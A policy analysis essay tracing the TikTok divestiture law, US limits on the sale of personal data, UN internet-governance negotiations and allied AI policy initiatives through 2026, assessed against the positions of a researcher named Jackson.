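The April 2024 law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, according to Free Press' *A Federal TikTok Ban Is a 'Misguided Detour'* (2024). If it did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The law did not penalize users, as Teachout (2025) noted in *On TikTok, the Supreme Court Did the Right Thing*, so it avoided the harshest kind of enforcement Jackson and her co-authors had feared. Jackson said the law did not address the security risks.

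The authors had predicted that a ban based on a theoretical threat would probably fail under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They compared it to closing a bookshop because criminals might use it. In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China and accepted the government's forecast of the risk without requiring proof of past misuse. It agreed that many companies collect such data, but held that TikTok's scale and "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" justified treating it differently. It also held that Congress may address one part of a problem at a time.

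In fairness, the authors were analysing an outright ban, while this law allowed a sale instead. AEI's *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban* credited that design with helping the appeals court avoid harder speech questions. The ruling also provided some of the public reasoning that a CFIUS order would have lacked.

TikTok shut down in the United States and came back in less than a day, on January 19, 2025 (Kelly, *TikTok v. Garland*). President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while his administration looked for buyers. The postponements may be a worse precedent than the law itself, because a government that wants to do the same can cite a president who set aside a statute while bargaining over who would own a media company.

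The authors had also thought a sale unlikely without a diplomatic breakthrough, because Beijing opposed exporting the algorithm. Washington and Beijing reached a deal in principle in September 2025, and it closed on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45 percent of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent, the stake at which the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled.

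ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm. The new company licenses it and has said it will retrain it on American data, while Oracle checks compliance with the security terms. This arrangement looks a lot like Project Texas with new shareholders, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 law, which defines an acceptable sale as one that ends cooperation on the algorithm. Oracle is also an odd choice for this role because it was itself a large data broker. In April 2024, Jackson called the idea of giving it TikTok's data a "perfect encapsulation" of incoherent policy.

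Beijing can no longer simply order the majority owner to hand over Americans' data, which is a real gain, but the worry about hidden influence over the feed remains. According to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), TikTok representatives are due at a House committee's roundtable on December 15 to answer questions about Chinese influence on the algorithm, after the company withdrew from an earlier session. The executive branch seems more relaxed. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that federal employees could have TikTok on official devices again. *tiktok ban*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick, Bode and colleagues, criticises that decision. The device ban was the one existing measure that Jackson and her co-authors thought might reduce a specific risk.

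Jackson does not appear to have commented publicly on either the ruling or the sale.

### Limits on selling Americans' data

On February 28, 2024, two weeks after the TikTok report came out, Biden ordered limits on bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", including China. This was the measure closest to Jackson's own argument, and she wrote for the Atlantic Council that it would close a "glaring national security gap". She added that the president had no power to stop the sale of genetic data inside the United States or to friendly countries, so that market would probably keep growing.

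Congress followed in April with a law, passed alongside the TikTok one, that bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Sherman told Hendrix that the law didn't cover companies selling data about their own users, so TikTok itself could still legally sell what it collected. In the Atlantic Council collection, Samantha Wong pointed out that China could also get around the law by buying data through a company in a third country.

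The Justice Department's rule under Biden's order, which took effect in April 2025, narrows both gaps. It covers companies that sell their own users' data above set volumes, and it requires buyers in other foreign countries to promise not to resell to China. Such promises need checking, and Sherman's team had found sellers who barely checked their customers. Still, Congress and the president have made the purchase that Jackson called "perfectly legal" mostly illegal, without a general privacy law.

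The other half of her remedy has made little progress. In January 2025 the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. Brokers can still compile files for American customers, and hackers can steal those files. The new TikTok company has promised transparency reports and outside certification, according to iHeart's *TikTok Finalizes Deal To Continue US Operations* (2026), but these promises do not bind its competitors.

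Jackson and her co-authors warned that without general rules there would be more "TikTok moments". One may have started in November 2026, when the House Select Committee on China published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), about Chinese models that American companies can download and run themselves. Companies can do this without sending any data to China, and there is no American subsidiary whose sale Congress could force, so neither the limits on data sales nor the TikTok law would help much.

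## The United Nations, allies and AI, from 2023

On May 27, 2024, three months after the TikTok report, Jackson spoke in Geneva at the yearly forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on the internet and development that began in 2003. She shared the session with ministers and regulators from Gabon, Colombia, Armenia, Lithuania, Burkina Faso and Iran. She was asked what the world was missing after more than a decade of talk about connecting people who are offline.

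Jackson (2024), in *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union’s World Summit on the Information Society*, said that connection is not a goal in itself and becomes "meaningful" only if people can use it to speak and organise freely, build businesses and share ideas.

She supported this with three figures. About 33 percent of the world's people are offline, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that hosts the forum. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, estimates that only 17 percent of people online live in countries where they can use the internet freely. Using Freedom House's research, ITU statistics and other data, Jackson's own team estimated that about 40 percent of all people, online or not, live under governments that restrict information and expression as a matter of policy. This last figure is the weakest of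 the three, because Jackson did not list the countries or explain how restrictive a government had to be to count.

She also argued that national averages don't show who is offline. Offline women outnumber offline men by 17 percent, up from 11 percent in 2019.

With Iran's deputy communications minister in the session, Jackson named Iran among the worst offenders and said no one should be killed for using the internet. She added that democracies also use similar tactics, especially around elections and often in the name of national security, though less systematically.

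She made five proposals:

- let communities identify their own needs and set the rules for their own access
- have governments and industry devise new ways to finance connections in hard-to-reach places
- secure users' human rights online, particularly data protection and privacy
- keep to open protocols and standards
- recommit to a distributed internet in which no government dictates the rules for everyone else

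Almost any government could accept local rules and new financing, but China and Iran would object to real privacy from the state and to a network that states don't control. Jackson replied that you can't separate these things, and that nobody should pretend connecting people is "values-neutral". Her proposal is weakest on funding. In her written submission, she mentions financing incentives and work with smaller companies but not who would pay, which is probably the first thing a minister from Burkina Faso would want to know.

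Jackson also said that dominance by any one company's or country's technology "inevitably leads to extractive and problematic dynamics". Her statement applies at least as well to American platforms as to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, which had a placard in the room.

### The Global Digital Compact

While Jackson was in Geneva, governments in New York were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Her team feared that it would create bodies that duplicated existing ones and weakened multistakeholder governance. Her colleagues explained most of this reasoning on a podcast, Hendrix (2024), *Internet Governance Is At A Crossroads*.

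No single body runs the existing system. Engineers write technical standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force, five regional registries hand out addresses, and ICANN, a non-governmental organisation in California, manages domain names. Konstantinos Komaitis said that the G77, a bloc of developing countries negotiating with China, wanted more state control and a bigger UN role in managing domain names. He thought the secretary-general's office, which was facilitating the talks, also hoped to centralise many of these functions within the UN.

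Kenton Thibaut, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, thought a duplicate body could weaken the multistakeholder system without China having to abolish it. If activity came to centre on the Compact, attention, staff and money would move there from the older forums. Engineers and activists could keep attending those forums, but less would happen there. Komaitis added that diplomats do politics in New York, while the UN's technical expertise is in Geneva.

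Jackson argued more generally that if states came to control the internet entirely, everyone would lose the ability to organise and speak freely on it. She admitted that stopping this meant relying on other states to argue against China's approach, and she called that reliance "not ideal". It is an awkward position for a defender of multistakeholder governance, but there was no obvious alternative in a negotiation between governments.

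Her colleagues differed on how much of the pressure came from Beijing. Thibaut said the bloc's drafts read almost like copies of Chinese official statements. Iria Puyosa, another Atlantic Council researcher, said Latin American governments had been talking about sovereignty over the internet since at least 2010, and that African governments mainly wanted infrastructure. Both could be right if China supplied the wording for demands other countries already had. In that case, warning those countries about China won't do much good, and Puyosa said such warnings backfire.

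### The complaint about American and European power

The G77 complained, with some basis, that the present system favours the United States and Europe. The US government set up ICANN and kept an oversight role for years while telling other countries that the internet was a global medium. It offered to give up that role only in 2014, after the Snowden leaks had led many governments to question the model. Komaitis also reported that policymakers in the Global South can't get big technology companies to answer the phone, because these companies lose little by leaving a small market.

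Jackson agreed with most of this. She said that if you asked most G77 governments whether they should have more of a say, "of course the answer is, yes". She also thought that someone in Senegal would see little difference between an American company and a Chinese one if both took their data and offered no recourse. The Atlantic Council also called these frustrations genuine when it announced a May 2024 event that she moderated with the American envoy for digital freedom and Denmark's tech ambassador. It worried that authoritarian governments would exploit these frustrations.

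However, Jackson did not think it was the moment for reform. She said she would love to be discussing reform, but protecting the foundations had to come first.

That seems reasonable for a negotiation due to finish within weeks, when the other side had already proposed its text. It is less convincing as a long-term position. In the same answer, Jackson said that if you keep putting off essential conversations, you eventually have them on terms you don't like. The governments asking for a larger role had already waited two decades, and "defence first" set no date for taking up their request.

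### Digital solidarity

On May 6, 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken released the State Department's first strategy for cyberspace and digital policy. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which brought cybersecurity, the digital economy and digital freedom together in one office, was largely responsible for implementing it. Fried and Jackson had welcomed the plans for the bureau in 2021.

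The strategy's central idea is "digital solidarity", which the department defined as "a willingness to work together on shared goals, to stand together" and to help partners build capacity. Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *What is Digital Solidarity?* (2024) credits the idea to Pablo Chavez, a fellow at CNAS and former technology executive. In GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy*, Adam Segal, an adviser at the bureau, said it means helping countries develop their digital systems, aiding them after an attack, and helping them build their own capacity. He said it was meant to counter digital sovereignty, the idea, promoted by many authoritarian states, that each government should control the internet within its borders.

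This was a better offer to the G77 than another warning about Huawei. Puyosa had said that African governments, companies and even civil society look at who delivers, and that China usually does. But this kind of solidarity costs money, and closing USAID presumably made it much harder to provide.

Jackson was one of eleven contributors to the Atlantic Council's notes on the strategy. Graham Brookie, who ran the council's technology programmes, wrote the introduction to those notes in the Atlantic Council's *International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). He praised the strategy for explicitly linking how the United States governs technology at home with how it deals with other countries, which is Jackson's main theme. He also called it more a statement of purpose than an achievement.

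Jackson sounded less pleased on the podcast that June, describing the domestic and international sides of American technology policy as "completely disconnected" and "incoherent". The two judgments are compatible because a diplomatic strategy can include a promise to connect the two sides, but Congress would have to pass the domestic laws.

In 2025 the Trump administration reorganised the State Department, placing the bureau under the department's economic arm and moving part of its security work to a new bureau for emerging threats. This undid some of the integration that the original bureau had been created to achieve.

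### What Jackson has said about AI

Jackson's public record on AI consists of only two comments from late 2023, each a few paragraphs in a collection by Atlantic Council experts, and some passing remarks. She does not discuss in any of them how the technology works or whether developers could lose control of it. She treats AI as one more technology that governments have to regulate.

In June 2023, Jackson said that technology was changing faster than governments could set standards for it. She was speaking at the launch of *Scaling trust on the web*, an Atlantic Council task force report on online safety. The task force had named generative AI as one of three developments likely to shape the future web.

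Jackson's first comment on AI policy, published in Brookie, Whitman and colleagues' collection *Experts react*, was about the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. The order required every federal agency to examine where AI affected its area. Jackson called this a major step towards a sectoral approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field, and thought it was "more than just posturing". She added that the US had based its position on a new G7 code of conduct on earlier American measures, such as a Commerce Department risk framework and voluntary principles negotiated with AI companies.

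This is her best AI example of domestic policy creating influence abroad. It also complicates her argument, because none of those American measures was a law. A government can apparently use its own voluntary rules to shape a voluntary international code.

Lloyd Whitman, another contributor, warned that a future administration could revoke much of what the order set in motion. Trump revoked the order itself on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

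Jackson's second comment came in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others based on their risk. In *Experts react*, a collection by Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, she was wary of firm opinions about a law whose final text nobody had seen. She advised watching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because its transparency rules would set a global standard for what technology companies disclose. She also wrote that the United States still had to work out how to pass a federal privacy law "to even have a shot at meaningfully engaging" on AI.

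This extends her 2021 position to include AI. In June 2024 she called the open internet the foundation for AI and other new technologies. She doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI since.

### The Freedom Online Coalition on AI

The Freedom Online Coalition has a longer record of work on AI than Jackson, and she seems to have had no part in that work. Its members issued their first statement on the subject, the *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), two years before ChatGPT came out.

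Nine months after the American chair's term ended, the State Department released a joint statement by the Freedom Online Coalition (2024) on how governments should use AI responsibly. The statement was the closest thing to a result from the chair's 2023 goal on AI and censorship.

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) goes further. Its signatories wrote that AI systems are already used systematically to suppress dissent and manipulate public debate. They called on governments and companies not to develop, deploy or export systems that can predictably undermine human rights, such as tools for unlawful surveillance or control of information. They also suggested coordinated reporting of misuse so that countries could warn one another.

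The export language is the part most relevant to digital authoritarianism because it covers the companies that sell repressive tools as well as the governments that buy them. But it is not binding, and only 24 members and Taiwan signed. The United States, which was still a member, did not sign, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia.

The coalition's work continued without the United States. Germany, the Netherlands and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law lead its task force on AI, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

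### What came out of the UN talks

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. They kept the commitment to multistakeholder governance of the internet and left the Internet Governance Forum as the main place to discuss it, so the outcome Jackson's team feared most didn't happen. That December, the Freedom Online Coalition still defended the multistakeholder approach at the UN in a statement published by Global Affairs Canada. A year later, at the end of the WSIS review, the General Assembly made the forum permanent, so it no longer depended on periodic renewals.

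The Compact led to two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. These bodies had less to duplicate than new bodies for domain names would have had. The coalition members who signed the 2025 statement welcomed both and asked for civil society to have a meaningful part in them. Their response is closer to the reform Jackson postponed than to the defence she put first.

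It is hard to know how much credit her team deserves for the text on internet governance, because many governments, companies and engineers lobbied for the same thing.

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, 60 countries, including China and India, supported a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to join it, according to Just Security. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

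Jackson also opposed central control of the internet, so the administration's position resembles hers on that narrow point. But she wanted democracies to attend and argue together for an alternative. If Thibaut was right that China gains when a new forum draws in other countries, then an American absence probably helps China, since the meetings take place anyway.

In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline is even tighter than the Compact's, and rushed negotiations between governments usually leave outsiders little time to comment on drafts.

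### Allies and the Paris Call

Jackson had wanted the United States and the European Union to work out compatible rules, but relations moved further from that goal. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States, punishing him for his work on the Digital Services Act, which he had championed as an EU commissioner.

In May 2026 European governments and lawmakers agreed to weaken the AI Act. They postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and exempted machinery, but also banned apps that make fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* describes complaints from European businesses, notably in Germany, "relentless pressure" from the Trump administration, and lobbying by big technology companies. Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional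 Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reports that critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to big technology companies.

This counts somewhat against Jackson's claim that the United States needed a privacy law before it could engage meaningfully on AI rules, since it seems to have influenced Europe's AI rules without one. But American pressure helped to delay and trim rules that Europeans had written, which is easier than persuading other countries to adopt American ones. European businesses also wanted many of the same changes, so American pressure may not have been decisive.

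Some allies have started to organise without the United States. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

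The format is close to the one Fried and Jackson proposed in 2021. The Paris Call also leaves the same problem open as their essay did, because it doesn't set a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.
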